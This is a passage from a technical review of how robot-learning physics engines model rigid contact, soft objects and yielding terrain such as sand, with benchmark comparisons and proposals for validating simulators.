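The *linear complementarity problem* replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided. The friction limit $\mu\lambda_N$ then applies separately to two perpendicular directions on the surface, so friction along the diagonal between them can reach $\sqrt{2}\,\mu\lambda_N$, 41% too much. If a cube slides at 10° to one axis, friction also acts in the wrong direction, at 45° to the axes instead of straight against the motion, because the force that removes the most energy lies at a corner of the pyramid. In a test by Le Lidec and colleagues, a cube that should have slid in a straight line drifted sideways. A pyramid with more sides reduces the error but takes more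 computation.

The *cone complementarity problem* keeps the round cone and turns the task into a convex optimization, which standard methods solve reliably. To achieve this, it requires the impulse and the contact velocity to be perpendicular as whole vectors:

$$\lambda_N c_N+\lambda_T\cdot c_T=0$$

For a sliding contact, the maximum dissipation principle makes the second term equal to $-\mu\lambda_N\|c_T\|$. If the normal force is not zero, then $c_N=\mu\|c_T\|$, so the bodies must move apart while they still press on each other. The sliding object hovers at a height of about $\Delta t\,\mu\|c_T\|$. At a sliding speed of 1 m/s, with $\mu = 0.5$ and a time step of 2 ms, the height is 1 mm. The gap shrinks with the time step and vanishes when the contact sticks. Le Lidec and colleagues write that roboticists still disagree about whether it matters in practice.

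MuJoCo, an engine common in reinforcement learning research, and Drake, an engine developed for robotics, both solve this convex problem. Both also make contact slightly soft, because their solution method does not work for perfectly rigid contact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, points out that the penetration under a steady load is therefore the load divided by the stiffness setting. With a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a fingertip that presses with 10 N sinks in by 1 mm. With 1,000 N/m, it sinks in by 1 cm.

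Drake offers a physically motivated way to set this softness. MuJoCo sets it to a small fraction of a quantity that depends on the masses and the contact geometry, which makes the equations easier to solve but does not reflect the material's properties. As a result, an object in MuJoCo rests at the same depth whatever its mass, whereas a heavier object sinks further into a real surface. MuJoCo also applies this softness to friction. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot standing still and found that this kind of softness made its feet oscillate sideways under a horizontal push, when dry friction should have held them in place.

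RaiSim, which researchers used to train some of the first learned policies that transferred to real quadrupeds, restores the Signorini condition but violates the maximum dissipation principle, so a sliding cube loses energy too slowly. Of the formulations that Le Lidec and colleagues tested on this cube, only the full NCP closely followed the energy curve that the three laws predict. They compared the simulations with equations, not with a real cube, so the test shows which engines obey the laws but not how well the laws describe real contact, such as a rubber foot on wet concrete.

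### Why a grasp is harder than walking

A solver can also introduce errors by stopping too early. Many engines, including PhysX, use a *Gauss-Seidel* method, which corrects the force at one contact at a time while holding the others fixed, then repeats the sweep. This takes little computation and is often accurate enough after a few sweeps. It works badly when contacts strongly affect each other, because each correction undoes part of the last one.

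Grasping makes this worse because a hand touches an object at many points and keeps touching it, so an error persists for the whole grasp. More than one set of contact forces can also produce the same motion. If a 20 N box stands on its four corners, each corner may carry 5 N, or two diagonally opposite corners may carry 10 N each and the others nothing. The box stays still in both cases, so the laws of rigid contact don't determine which answer is right. Le Lidec and colleagues found that contact-by-contact solvers returned extra forces that stretched or squeezed the object without affecting its motion. These forces distort any simulated force sensor or reward term that depends on contact force.

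The difference in mass between hand and object adds to the problem. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1 g cube, methods that solve one contact at a time failed to converge, while methods that solve all contacts together succeeded. No robot hand faces a ratio of a million to one, but accuracy fell steadily as the masses became less similar, and a robot finger can easily weigh many times more than the pen it holds.

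Walking is less sensitive to the choice of contact model. A walking robot has a few contacts at a time, and each lasts a fraction of a second. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same walking controller for a small quadruped, Solo-12, on several contact models. On flat ground with high friction ($\mu = 0.9$), the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground ($\mu = 0.3$) with bumps of about 10 cm, the RaiSim and CCP models produced clearly different speeds from the full NCP, though the NCP solver itself sometimes ran out of iterations there. The controller replanned continually from the robot's current state, which may have hidden some of the differences on flat ground.

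In the best-known comparison of physics engines on a grasp, from 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov simulated an arm and hand with 35 joints closed around a capsule, according to Abuelsamen. They looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held the capsule in each of four engines. These time steps ranged from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds, a factor of 500, and MuJoCo's was the longest. The engine with the shortest time step needs 500 times as many steps as MuJoCo for each simulated second.

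This result needs some caution. The test used only simple shapes, such as spheres and capsules, because all the engines had to run the same model. Erez and colleagues disclosed that they had written MuJoCo, and they left open whether better tuning would have helped the engines designed for games. All of these engines have changed since then. The test also measured whether the object stayed in the hand, which is weak evidence of whether the forces were right.

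### Replaying real grasps in different engines

Engineers can check an engine against reality by recording a robot's commands during a real task, sending the same commands to a simulated robot and comparing how the object moves in each case. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Genie Sim Benchmark* with a two-armed robot called G2 and five objects: a kettle, a box of gum, a sponge, a shuttlecock and a pen. The simulator did not attach the object to the gripper, so friction and contact forces had to hold it. The simulations ran in 1 ms steps.

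Yang and colleagues adjusted contact settings such as friction and softness in MuJoCo to make the simulated object follow the recorded one more closely. For the kettle, they also adjusted its shape and centre of mass. They then transferred the fitted values to PhysX, which has no equivalent for some of MuJoCo's contact settings. The table gives the typical distance (root mean square) between the simulated and the real object, in millimetres or in pixels of the camera image.

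| Object | MuJoCo, before → after fitting | PhysX, before → after the same changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 39.6 → 25.2 mm | 38.7 → 26.2 mm |
| Gum box | 12.8 → 12.2 mm | 11.0 → 11.5 mm |
| Sponge | 35.0 → 20.8 mm | 25.5 → 524.6 mm, lift failed |
| Shuttlecock | 19.7 → 11.2 px | 97.4 → 97.4 px, rolled away |
| Pen | 9.3 → 9.5 px | 203.5 → 251.1 px, rolled away |

Fitting helped with the kettle in both MuJoCo and PhysX. For the sponge, the fitted values cut the error by 40% in MuJoCo, but in PhysX they made the robot fail to pick it up. The fitted values carried over well to MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors and treats contact the same way. The sponge's error there fell from 59.9 to 21.8 mm. Yang and colleagues suspect that PhysX did not reproduce the soft contact that MuJoCo relied on, but they do not rule out other differences between the engines.

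In PhysX, the shuttlecock and the pen rolled away before the gripper closed. When Yang and colleagues removed rolling resistance from MuJoCo, the objects rolled away there too, which supports missing rolling resistance as the cause. They kept both objects in place in PhysX by artificially damping their rotation. For the pen, the damping removed more than half of any spin within 2 milliseconds. This damping lets the task succeed but does not correspond to any measured property of a pen on a table.

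A close match in gripper angle can hide unrealistic contact. Yang and colleagues fitted the sponge again, this time directly in PhysX, and let the fingers sink into it. The error in the gripper's angle fell from 0.82 to 0.01 radians, so the simulated fingers now closed almost exactly as far as the real ones. The error in the sponge's position barely changed, from 25.5 to 24.9 mm. The penetration of the finger pads rose from about 0.10 mm to 35.92 mm, which is more than the thickness of the sponge (31.8 mm). The simulator represented the sponge as a rigid box, so the fingers could reach their real positions only by passing into it instead of compressing it. Nobody had measured how far the real sponge was compressed or how hard it pushed back.

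The fitted numbers are also poor estimates of physical properties. The best friction coefficient for the same sponge was 1.54 in MuJoCo and 1.2 in a later PhysX fit. For the kettle, the error during the fitted part of the recording stayed between 29.1 and 30.1 mm for any assumed mass from 0.2 to 1.6 kg, so the kettle's mass could not be determined from the recording. A policy trained with the wrong mass might do well on this motion but drop the kettle when moving it faster.

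Each object appeared in only one real recording, and the later part of that recording, used as a check, was not independent of the fitting. The replays therefore show that settings can fail to transfer between engines, but not how often. In free motion, by contrast, the arm model matched all the measured joint angles to within about 2 degrees on a 33-second recording that was not used to fit it.

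Camera errors complicate comparisons between simulated and measured contact. The DeXtreme project trained a robot hand to turn a cube, and Abuelsamen describes a replay from it in which the simulated hand and cube overlapped. The DeXtreme paper attributes the overlap to errors in the estimated position of the cube, which placed the cube inside the fingers before the engine had computed anything. Other researchers often cite the overlap as a failure of the contact model.

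Few studies connect a measured model error to success on hardware. In one that Abuelsamen cites, researchers calibrated a simulator several times and tried the resulting grasps on a real robot. Grasps from the calibration with the smallest error in predicted motion succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, while those from the calibration with the largest error failed in all 10. Ten attempts are enough to show that these two calibrations differ, but not how accurate a simulator must be for a given success rate.

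### Simulated touch

Simulated touch sensors rely on the engine's contact forces, so errors in those forces affect their readings. TACTO, a simulator for sensors that film the deformation of a soft gel, takes the contact force from an ordinary rigid-body engine and draws the image that the gel would produce. Abuelsamen reports that a neural network trained on simulated images to estimate an object's position by touch was off by 1.66 mm on average, compared with 0.76 mm for one trained on just 128 real examples.

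Taxim, another simulator, uses recordings of real objects pressed into the gel, and its images resemble real ones more closely than TACTO's do. However, it covers only slow pressing and leaves out slip, which a hand needs to detect to avoid dropping objects.

Tactile Genesis uses penetration depth as the sensor signal. Its on-off contact sensor switches on when the depth exceeds 0.5 mm and off when it falls below 0.2 mm. In an engine with soft contact, the force that triggers such a sensor therefore depends on the chosen stiffness. It is 0.5 N at 1,000 N/m and 5 N at 10,000 N/m. A policy could learn to grip far too hard or too gently because the stiffness was set to keep the solver stable.

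So far, this affects few robots. Only eight of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey used a physical touch sensor in the final policy, and most of those reduced its signal to contact or no contact. Simplifying the signal makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the simulated force, but it discards most of what the sensor measures.

### Speed against fidelity

Fast physics engines made current training methods practical. Abuelsamen cites the task of training a robot hand to turn a cube, which originally took 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs. With Isaac Gym, which runs PhysX on GPUs, it took less than an hour on a single GPU.

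*ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the iterative solver altogether. The engine predicts where bodies would move without contact, then applies contact forces proportional to the predicted violation of the contact laws, much like a spring and damper. It treats each contact independently, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of contacts. In crowded scenes, it ran two to three times as fast as MuJoCo Warp.

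ComFree-Sim's accuracy depends on its stiffness setting. Borse and colleagues dropped stacks of small objects, about 5 cm across, onto a flat box and measured the average penetration. It was 1.7 mm in MuJoCo Warp and between 0.9 and 3.9 mm in ComFree-Sim. They measured the threefold speed advantage at the setting that gave 3.9 mm. They did not report the speed at stiffer settings, but most of the advantage would probably remain because a stiffer setting needs the same number of operations per contact.

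Borse and colleagues also tested ComFree-Sim on a real LEAP Hand, a low-cost robot hand with four fingers. The controller repeatedly simulated 256 possible command sequences about 0.2 seconds ahead, combined the most promising ones and carried out the first command. The hand turned objects to the target position in 82 of 160 trials with ComFree-Sim, compared with 39 of 160 with MuJoCo Warp. The stiffness was close to the setting with the deepest penetration. Final errors in successful trials were similar with both engines, which suggests that the higher success rate came from faster planning. Each command took 14 to 28 ms to plan with ComFree-Sim and 34 to 69 ms with MuJoCo Warp. However, the contact model and the speed changed together, so the test can't separate their effects, and Borse and colleagues were evaluating their own engine.

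This favours speed for controllers that simulate while the robot moves, since they can correct an error at the next command. The case for speed is weaker when a policy is trained in advance, because training rewards behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. Faster physics may also save little training time. In MuJoCo Playground, a set of training environments, neural network updates take most of the time and physics only a few percent, according to Abuelsamen. If physics takes 5% of the time, an engine half as fast makes training 5% longer. Physics is likely to take a larger share for robot hands with many contacts, but researchers who report only simulation speed cannot tell how much a slower, more accurate engine would lengthen training.

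### What a contact simulator would need

Friction and softness values should come from measurements of the materials, because values fitted to a single motion compensate for errors elsewhere in the engine, as the two friction coefficients for one sponge illustrate. Pressing, dragging and shaking an object in separate tests would distinguish its softness, friction and mass better than recording a single pick-up.

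The shapes used for collisions also need checking. Many simulators draw a detailed object but compute contact with a simpler one. If a mug is represented by a single convex shape, both the cup and the gap in the handle are filled in. A simulated finger then can't hook through the handle as a real one could, and changing the friction doesn't correct this.

Researchers should report penetration along with success rates. Abuelsamen found that the word "penetration" never appears in the paper introducing Isaac Gym, although other NVIDIA code already computes penetration depth for assembly tasks and reduces the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre. Of the 21 methods in the survey that train a hand to turn an object it is holding, none penalises penetration in the policy's reward. If a deeper overlap gives a firmer grip in simulation, nothing in the reward discourages it. Published depths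 are hard to compare because they come from falling humanoids, small blocks and calculations for a point mass at rest.

Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, can run on PhysX or MuJoCo Warp, which produce different contact errors, so the simulator's name alone does not identify the physics used. To reproduce a result, a reader needs to know the engine, the solver, the time step and the number of solver iterations. The Isaac Lab paper does not give the time step or the number of solver iterations for any task.

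The largest gap is in validation under load. No paper in Abuelsamen's survey reports how deep a simulated fingertip sinks into an object it is gripping, and Yang and colleagues had no measured contact forces to compare with their replays. A suitable test would be to press a fingertip fitted with force sensors against an object, record force, displacement and the onset of slip, and then repeat the motion in the simulator with all settings fixed. The test would also need loads and speeds that were not used to fit the simulator, because a simulator that reproduces a gentle grip may still mispredict the force at which the object slips.

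## What simulating soft objects and yielding ground requires

Yang and colleagues' simulator represented a sponge as a rigid box, and most simulators for walking robots treat the ground as rigid. Robots that fold laundry, thread cables or cross a beach need better models of soft material. These models take much more computation and need values for properties such as stiffness, damping and internal friction, which engineers rarely measure.

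### Why soft objects need so many variables

Six numbers describe where a rigid object is and which way it faces. A cloth can bend anywhere, so no finite list of numbers describes its shape exactly. Simulators approximate it with a set of points and track three coordinates for each. With points one centimetre apart, a 50 × 70 cm towel has 3,621 points and therefore 10,863 *degrees of freedom*, the independent numbers that fix its shape and position. Halving the spacing roughly quadruples this number for a cloth and multiplies it by about eight for a solid object such as a sponge.

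A cable needs fewer points because it is thin, but the simulator must also track its twist, since a twisted cable forms loops when it goes slack. Soft body tissue grows stiffer as it stretches and is often stiffer in one direction than another, so one stiffness value per point doesn't describe it. Soft objects also touch themselves, and the simulator must compute a force for each contact. A crumpled towel can have hundreds of contacts between its folds.

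### Four ways to represent soft material

A *mass-spring* model treats the object as small masses that springs hold together. Jiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *PhysTwin*, use this kind of model to copy real objects from video. The motion of mass $i$ follows

$$m_i\dot v_i=\sum_j\Big[k_{ij}\big(\|x_j-x_i\|-l_{ij}\big)n_{ij}-c\,(v_i-v_j)\Big]+F_i$$

where $x$ and $v$ are positions and velocities, $k_{ij}$ is the stiffness of the spring between masses $i$ and $j$, $l_{ij}$ its natural length and $n_{ij}$ its direction. The constant $c$ sets the damping, and $F_i$ contains gravity, collisions and the pull of a hand. Each step needs little computation, but stiff springs force the simulator to take very short steps. For a 0.1 g mass on a single spring of 1,000 N/m, the usual update becomes unstable above about 0.6 ms, and a spring four times as stiff halves that limit.

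*Position-based dynamics* skips the forces and corrects positions directly. If two neighbouring points are 11 mm apart and should be 10 mm apart, the method moves each half a millimetre towards the other. It does this for every pair in turn, then repeats the sweep several times. This is fast and stable even with long time steps. In the basic form, however, more sweeps or shorter time steps make the material stiffer, so the stiffness setting does not correspond to a measurable property of the material.

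The *finite-element method* divides the object into small triangles or tetrahedra and uses a material law to compute how strongly each one resists deformation. The law's parameters are physical properties, such as Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) and Poisson's ratio (how much the material thins when stretched). The method usually must solve a large system of equations at every step, and it works poorly when elements become extremely distorted.

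The *material point method* (MPM) represents a material as particles that carry its mass and deformation. At each step, it transfers the particles' data to a grid, computes forces and new velocities there, and uses the results to move the particles. The particles have no fixed neighbours, so the material can flow, tear or merge, which makes the method suitable for dough and sand. Fine grids require a lot of computation.

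In *MorphTwin*, Hong, Fan and colleagues (2026) timed several simulators of real soft objects on one graphics card. The mass-spring system PhysTwin computed 48 frames a second for solid objects and 25 for cloth-like ones. DeformMaster, which combines MPM with a neural network, computed 19 for solid objects and 22 for cloth-like ones. These speeds would let a person play with a simulated toy, but they are far too low for ordinary reinforcement learning. At 30 frames a second, the 147 million steps that Rudin and colleagues used to train ANYmal would take 57 days.

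Overlap does lasting damage in a simulation of thin material. Once one layer of a towel has passed through another, the engine has no record of which side it belongs on, and the layers may stay tangled. *Incremental potential contact*, a method often combined with finite elements, prevents this with an energy that appears when two surfaces come closer than a small threshold $\hat d$:

$$b(d)=-(d-\hat d)^2\ln\frac{d}{\hat d}\qquad\text{for } 0<d<\hat d$$

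The energy grows without limit as the distance $d$ approaches zero. The solver also checks the path of every surface during an update and shortens the update so that no two surfaces meet. Surfaces that don't overlap at the start therefore never overlap later, whatever the stiffness of the material. Each step requires solving an optimization problem and checking a large number of distances.

This guarantee covers only geometry. A simulated towel that never passes through the table can still slide twice as far as the real one because its friction coefficient is wrong. Someone still has to measure the towel's friction, stiffness and thickness.

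### Simulated cloth against real cloth

Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation*, compared four physics engines with recordings of real cloth. Two robot arms held a 50 × 70 cm towel, linen cloth or chequered cloth by its corners. In one task they flung it through the air, and in the other they slowly lowered it onto a table and dragged it. A depth camera recorded its shape 30 times a second. An automatic search chose the engine settings that best reproduced each cloth and motion.

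The table gives the remaining error, which is the average distance from a point on the simulated cloth to the nearest recorded point on the real one. Each distance is the sum of the differences along the three axes. Each range covers the three cloths.

| Engine | Model | Fling | Slow drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Mass-spring | 6.7–7.9 cm | 7.6–8.3 cm |
| SOFA | Finite elements | 6.1–7.8 cm | 7.3–10.2 cm |
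| Bullet | Finite elements | 11.6–15.5 cm | 7.8–9.7 cm |
| Flex | Position-based | 16.0–16.8 cm | 7.2–8.0 cm |

By the same measure, the real cloths differed from one another by 2.3 to 5.4 cm during the fling and by 1.8 to 2.4 cm during the drag. So even after fitting, a real cloth of a different fabric matched the real towel more closely than any simulated towel did. Part of the error may come from the camera, which cannot record cloth hidden behind a fold. A simulated point there counts as wrong even if its position is right, because there is no recorded point nearby.

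SOFA and Bullet both used finite elements, but Bullet's error in the fling was 1.5 to 2 times SOFA's, so the type of model does not explain the ranking. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Bullet's settings, which also affect how firmly the simulated arms hold the cloth. They chose MuJoCo as the most suitable engine for robot learning because SOFA has no robot models.

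A fitted stiffness is also specific to the time step used to fit it, so the settings need refitting whenever the step changes. MuJoCo and Bullet became unstable at 10 steps a second. With Flex and SOFA, shorter steps didn't improve the match and sometimes made it worse. The search for settings used the same motions as the test, so errors on a new motion could be larger. None of the three cloths was stiff, and the benchmark contains no jeans or shirts.

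### Copying an object from video

Jiang and colleagues fit a separate model to each object. Three depth cameras film a person lifting, stretching or squeezing a rope, a soft toy, a cloth or a package for 1 to 10 seconds. A generative model fills in the parts of the shape that the cameras miss, and the program connects nearby points with springs. The program first searches for a single stiffness for the whole object, the reach of the springs and the collision settings, then adjusts tens of thousands of springs individually to bring the simulated motion closer to the video.

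Jiang and colleagues fitted their models to the first 70% of each of 22 recordings and checked the result against points they marked by hand. The average error was 9 mm in the fitted part and 22 mm in the rest. The error was 18 mm when they tested the models on new ways of handling the same object, such as stretching it with two hands after a video of one hand lifting it. These are good results for a few seconds of video, but they measure only where the object went, since the cameras recorded no forces.

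### Why the wrong material can fit the video

If we multiply every mass, stiffness and damping constant in the mass-spring equation above by ten, the weight of each point also grows tenfold. So does the friction under the object, since friction is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together. Both sides of the equation grow by the same factor, so the object moves as before if the hand follows the same path. We therefore can't tell from video whether a toy is light and soft or ten times as heavy and ten times as stiff. A robot needs ten times the force to lift the second toy, and a policy trained in simulation on the wrong one could drop or crush the real toy.

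Errors in friction and stiffness can also cancel out. When a robot slowly drags a cable across a table, friction bends the cable and stiffness straightens it. The cable's shape depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two, so doubling both would barely change a video of the drag. Lifting the cable off the table removes the friction, so its sag depends only on its stiffness and weight.

Tests by Hong and colleagues confirm that the choice of motion matters. When they estimated an object's mass in simulation from known forces, the error was 34% when the object stood still under a constant load and 0.1% when the forces made it move. Every friction value fitted equally well until the object slid against something. Because ordinary videos seldom meet these conditions, the researchers fixed the density and estimated only the elastic properties.

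A model can also be unable to represent the right material at all. If springs run equally in all directions and every part of the object stretches evenly, the network's resistance to changes of volume, $K$, is always 5/3 of its resistance to changes of shape, $S$. Poisson's ratio is then fixed:

$$\nu=\frac{3K-2S}{2(3K+S)}=\frac14$$

When such a model stretches by 10%, it thins by 2.5%, however stiff its springs are. A rubbery material with a Poisson's ratio of 0.4 would thin by 4%, and a cork-like one with a ratio near zero would hardly thin at all. Hong and colleagues ran PhysTwin on 14 synthetic objects whose true ratios lay between 0.01 and 0.40, and its estimates all fell between 0.238 and 0.251.

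The proposed method adds internal points that can shift relative to their neighbours, so the two kinds of resistance can be adjusted separately. This reduced the average error in Poisson's ratio from 0.096 to 0.023. On the same objects, the similarity between predicted and actual video frames hardly changed, from 16.28 to 16.35 decibels, so a researcher who compared the two models only by their videos could easily have missed that one had the material badly wrong.

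### Predicting whether a policy will succeed

An inaccurate material model may not matter if the simulator still shows which policies work. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, using PhysTwin models and realistic camera images. A robot arm packed a plush toy into a box, threaded a rope through a clip and pushed a rigid T-shaped block to a target. The team ran policies from four learning methods, saved at different stages of training, from matching starting positions in simulation and reality.

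The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.94 for the plush toy, 0.90 for the rope and 0.92 for the block. In Isaac Lab, which modeled the rope as a chain of rigid links, the rope's correlation was only 0.24. Isaac Lab could not simulate the grasp of the toy stably enough to test it.

To test how much the fitted stiffness contributed, Zhang and colleagues replaced the individual spring values with one value for the whole object. The correlation fell to 0.69 for the toy and 0.83 for the rope. Without correction of the camera colours, the correlation was 0.81 for the toy, 0.71 for the rope and 0.53 for the block. For the rope and the block, omitting colour correction lowered the correlation more than simplifying the physics did.

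A high correlation means that better policies in simulation tend to be better in reality, but the success rates can still differ, and for some policies they clearly did. The real success rates are also uncertain, because each policy had only 16 to 27 trials per task. For example, 10 successes in 20 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73% for the true rate.

All these policies learned from human demonstrations on the real robot, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, as a policy trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning might. The result therefore supports using such models to choose between finished policies, but it is much weaker evidence for training policies in them.

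### Learned dynamics models

A *learned dynamics model* is a neural network that predicts the next state of an object from its current state and the robot's action. It learns from recordings, so engineers don't have to choose a material law or identify its parameters. The network can in principle capture effects that standard models leave out, such as wet cloth clinging to a surface. However, its predictions can violate physics in situations that the recordings don't cover.

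Jiang and colleagues trained such a network, GS-Dynamics, on the same short videos as PhysTwin. Its average error was 22 mm on the part of each video used for training and 70 mm on the rest, where PhysTwin's was 22 mm. When the object was handled in new ways, the average error was 38 mm for GS-Dynamics and 18 mm for PhysTwin.

Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with PGND, a network that predicts how particles move. On 15 recordings, PGND's error rose from 19 mm on the training frames to 80 mm on later ones, while PhysTwin's rose from 17 to 32 mm. The two were almost equally accurate on the training frames, so a good fit there did not show that PGND would stay accurate later.

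Both comparisons come from researchers who were promoting a spring model, and a few seconds of video is very little training data for a neural network. Training on hundreds of interactions with similar objects might narrow the difference. But a policy in training tries actions that nobody recorded, and these networks perform worst on those actions. Singh's learned simulators for ANYmal failed in a similar way.

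Simulators can also combine physics with learning. DeformMaster uses MPM for the basic motion and a neural network for corrections. In Hong and colleagues' comparison on 20 scenes, its error on later frames was 24 mm, about the same as the 23 mm for PhysTwin, which uses plain springs. The physical part kept DeformMaster's predictions from drifting far, but the corrections gave it no clear advantage over PhysTwin.

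### What a soft-object simulator would need

The *material model* must be able to represent the object. Solids need separate values for resistance to changes in volume and in shape. Cloth needs separate values for stretching, shearing and bending, because a woven fabric stretches more along its diagonal than along its threads. Hong and colleagues' method assumes the same elasticity in all directions, so it does not cover this difference. Dough and crumpled paper also need a rule for deformation that remains after the force is removed.

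The simulator's parameters should be ones that the available data can determine. Video alone gives only ratios, such as stiffness to mass. Weighing the object on an inexpensive kitchen scale gives its mass and so removes the largest ambiguity.

The remaining measurements need separate tests, as they do for rigid objects. A gripper with a force sensor could pull, bend and press the object while cameras record its shape, then drag it across the table to measure friction. Repeating each motion at fast and slow speeds would help separate damping from stiffness.

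The speed required depends on whether the simulator is used to evaluate policies or to train them. Zhang and colleagues evaluated finished policies at 5 to 30 frames a second on one graphics card, and with several cards this was several times faster than real trials. Training like Rudin and colleagues' requires more than 120,000 steps a second in total.

As with rigid contact, validation data should include forces and motions not used to fit the simulator. For example, a simulator fitted to a slow drag could be tested on a fling. The cloth benchmark provides the cloth's shape during both motions but no contact forces, so it can't be used to check whether a simulated gripper pulls as hard as a real one.

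### Shape, friction and yielding in terrain

Ground can be difficult because of its shape, its friction or the way it yields, and these vary independently. Wet tiles are flat and hard but slippery, stairs have an awkward shape but offer good grip, and dry sand can be level but still sink and slide away under a foot. A simulator can represent shape with a surface and friction with a coefficient, but for yielding it needs a law that relates the force on the foot to the foot's movement through the ground.

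Most walking policies that use cameras or laser scanners receive a *height map*, a grid with one height for each patch of ground. In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a full-size humanoid robot with such a map. In simulation, it crossed gaps, beams, a raised stage, stairs and slopes, all of them rigid, in 94 to 100% of attempts. The reward included a penalty for footholds where the sole hung over an edge or the toe came too close to a step. Without this penalty, success in descending stairs fell from 94% to 86%, so detailed knowledge of shape helps.

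The same foothold could fail on ground that moves. A height map shows the top of the snow but not how far the foot will sink. A loose stone looks the same as a fixed one. In tall grass, the scanner measures the tips of the blades, and the foot passes through them. The map also stores only one height per patch, so it cannot represent both a low branch and the ground beneath it.

### Modelling sand

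The most detailed approach, the *discrete element method*, computes the forces between individual grains. A patch of sand one metre square and 10 cm deep contains about 900 million grains if each is half a millimetre across and they fill 60% of the space. In *GM-Loco*, Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that this method takes too much computation for training. MPM treats the sand as a continuous material and needs less computation, but they judge it impractical for the thousands of parallel simulations that reinforcement learning uses.

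*Resistive force theory* (RFT) leaves out the grains altogether. It divides the surface of the foot into small pieces, looks up the resistance on each piece and adds the results:

$$F=\int_{\text{below surface}}\alpha\,|z|\,dS,\qquad \alpha=\rho\,g\,f(\tilde\mu)\,\mathbf{G}$$

Here $z$ is the depth of a piece, $dS$ is its area, $\rho$ is the density of the sand, $g$ is gravity, and $\tilde\mu$ is the friction between the grains. The vector $\mathbf{G}$ depends on the directions in which the piece faces and moves. If the vertical part of $\alpha$ is 1 N/cm³, a flat 200 cm² foot carrying 400 N sinks 2 cm. In sand with half the resistance, it sinks 4 cm.

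With the formula for $f$ that Kamohara and colleagues use, raising the internal friction $\tilde\mu$ from 0.4 to 0.5 nearly doubles the resistance. Density and internal friction appear only as a product, so a robot cannot use how far it sinks to determine each one separately. It doesn't need to in this model, because the product alone determines the strength of the ground.

The formula is fast because the simulator only has to evaluate it at a limited number of points on each foot. One limitation is that the force depends on the direction of movement but not on the speed, so a foot that strikes the sand at 2 m/s meets the same resistance as one that presses in slowly. Another is that in Kamohara and colleagues' version, the surface always stays at its original height, so a foot stepping into an old footprint is treated as if it were landing on undisturbed sand.

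### Learning to walk and run on sand

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion on Deformable Terrain*, Choi, Ji and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning with a model of sand to train a four-legged robot to run on sand. As a foot sinks, the grains beneath it jam together into a cone that moves with it. The foot has to accelerate this extra mass, so the resistance it meets depends on how abruptly it lands. Choi and colleagues adjusted the model to train the policy on surfaces ranging from very soft sand to hard ground.

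According to Kamohara and colleagues, the cone model covers only the force perpendicular to the ground, and earlier work added ordinary friction or spring-like forces for sideways motion. Their simulator uses RFT for both the perpendicular and sideways forces. The cone model accounts for the inertia of the grains but not the direction of the foot's movement, and RFT does the reverse.

Kamohara and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in Isaac Lab with the RFT model. The policy learned through teacher-student distillation to infer the ground's strength from the robot's joint and body-motion sensors. It also learned to change how high the robot lifts its feet and how quickly it steps as the ground becomes softer. The robot then walked in circles, ran and jumped on real basalt grains, dry sand and beach sand.

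The policy also succeeded much more often than the comparison policies in an MPM simulation. This test is not fully independent, because the function $\mathbf{G}$ comes from a fit to MPM simulations of plates pushed into grains. An error common to MPM models could therefore affect both training and testing. The trials on real sand do not have this problem.

Another simulation study, *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026), compared a granular model with rigid contact for a robot on lunar soil. The granular model took about as long to compute as rigid contact. It changed the gait and raised the average and maximum motor torque, so an engineer who relied on rigid contact could choose motors that are too weak. The granular model also occasionally produced wildly varying contact forces that threw the simulated robot into the air or sent it sliding,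 and a policy could learn to exploit these forces during training.

Lee and colleagues' ANYmal walked through mud and snow without a model of yielding ground, so not every robot needs one. A four-legged robot at moderate speed has time to correct a step that sinks. A running humanoid has less time and fewer feet on the ground, so a good model of yielding probably helps it more. To settle this, researchers would have to run the same robot on the same sand with two policies, one trained on rigid ground and one on granular ground, and raise the speed until one fails.

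### What a terrain simulator would need

For dry sand, the force law should depend on the depth, direction and speed of the foot, and the simulator should keep a record of footprints. Mud and snow need different laws, because mud sticks to the foot and snow compacts permanently. A loose stone is better modelled as a separate rigid body.

Engineers can measure the strength of sand by pushing a plate into it at several angles and recording force against depth. They have to loosen and level the sand between tests because each push compacts it. Dragging the plate sideways shows how the resistance changes with direction, and repeating the tests at running speed would show the effect of speed, which RFT leaves out. Damp sand needs its own series of tests because, unlike dry sand, it holds together.

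Speed is less of an obstacle for yielding ground than for soft objects, since simple force laws already run fast enough for training. Validation is the bigger problem, because a robot may stay upright on a beach either because its ground model is good or because its gait tolerates the model's errors. Measuring the forces on each foot and how far it sinks and slips would show which explanation is right, especially on a type of sand not used to fit the model.

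## Transfer experiments with randomization, calibration and learned corrections

To find out why a policy transfers, researchers can change one part of its training and test the results on the same robot.

### How a controlled transfer experiment works

Researchers train several versions of a policy that differ in one ingredient, such as whether friction varies during training, and keep the reward, the robot model and the amount of training the same. Then they run every version on the same hardware, from the same starting positions and with the same definition of success. If the version without the ingredient fails more often, the ingredient probably helped on that robot and that task.

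The results of a transfer experiment vary by chance for two reasons. An object may start in an easy or a difficult position, and running more trials averages this out. Training also starts from random network weights, so two runs of the same program produce different policies. Testing ten policies from separate training runs therefore gives better evidence about the method than running ten trials of one policy, which measures only that policy.

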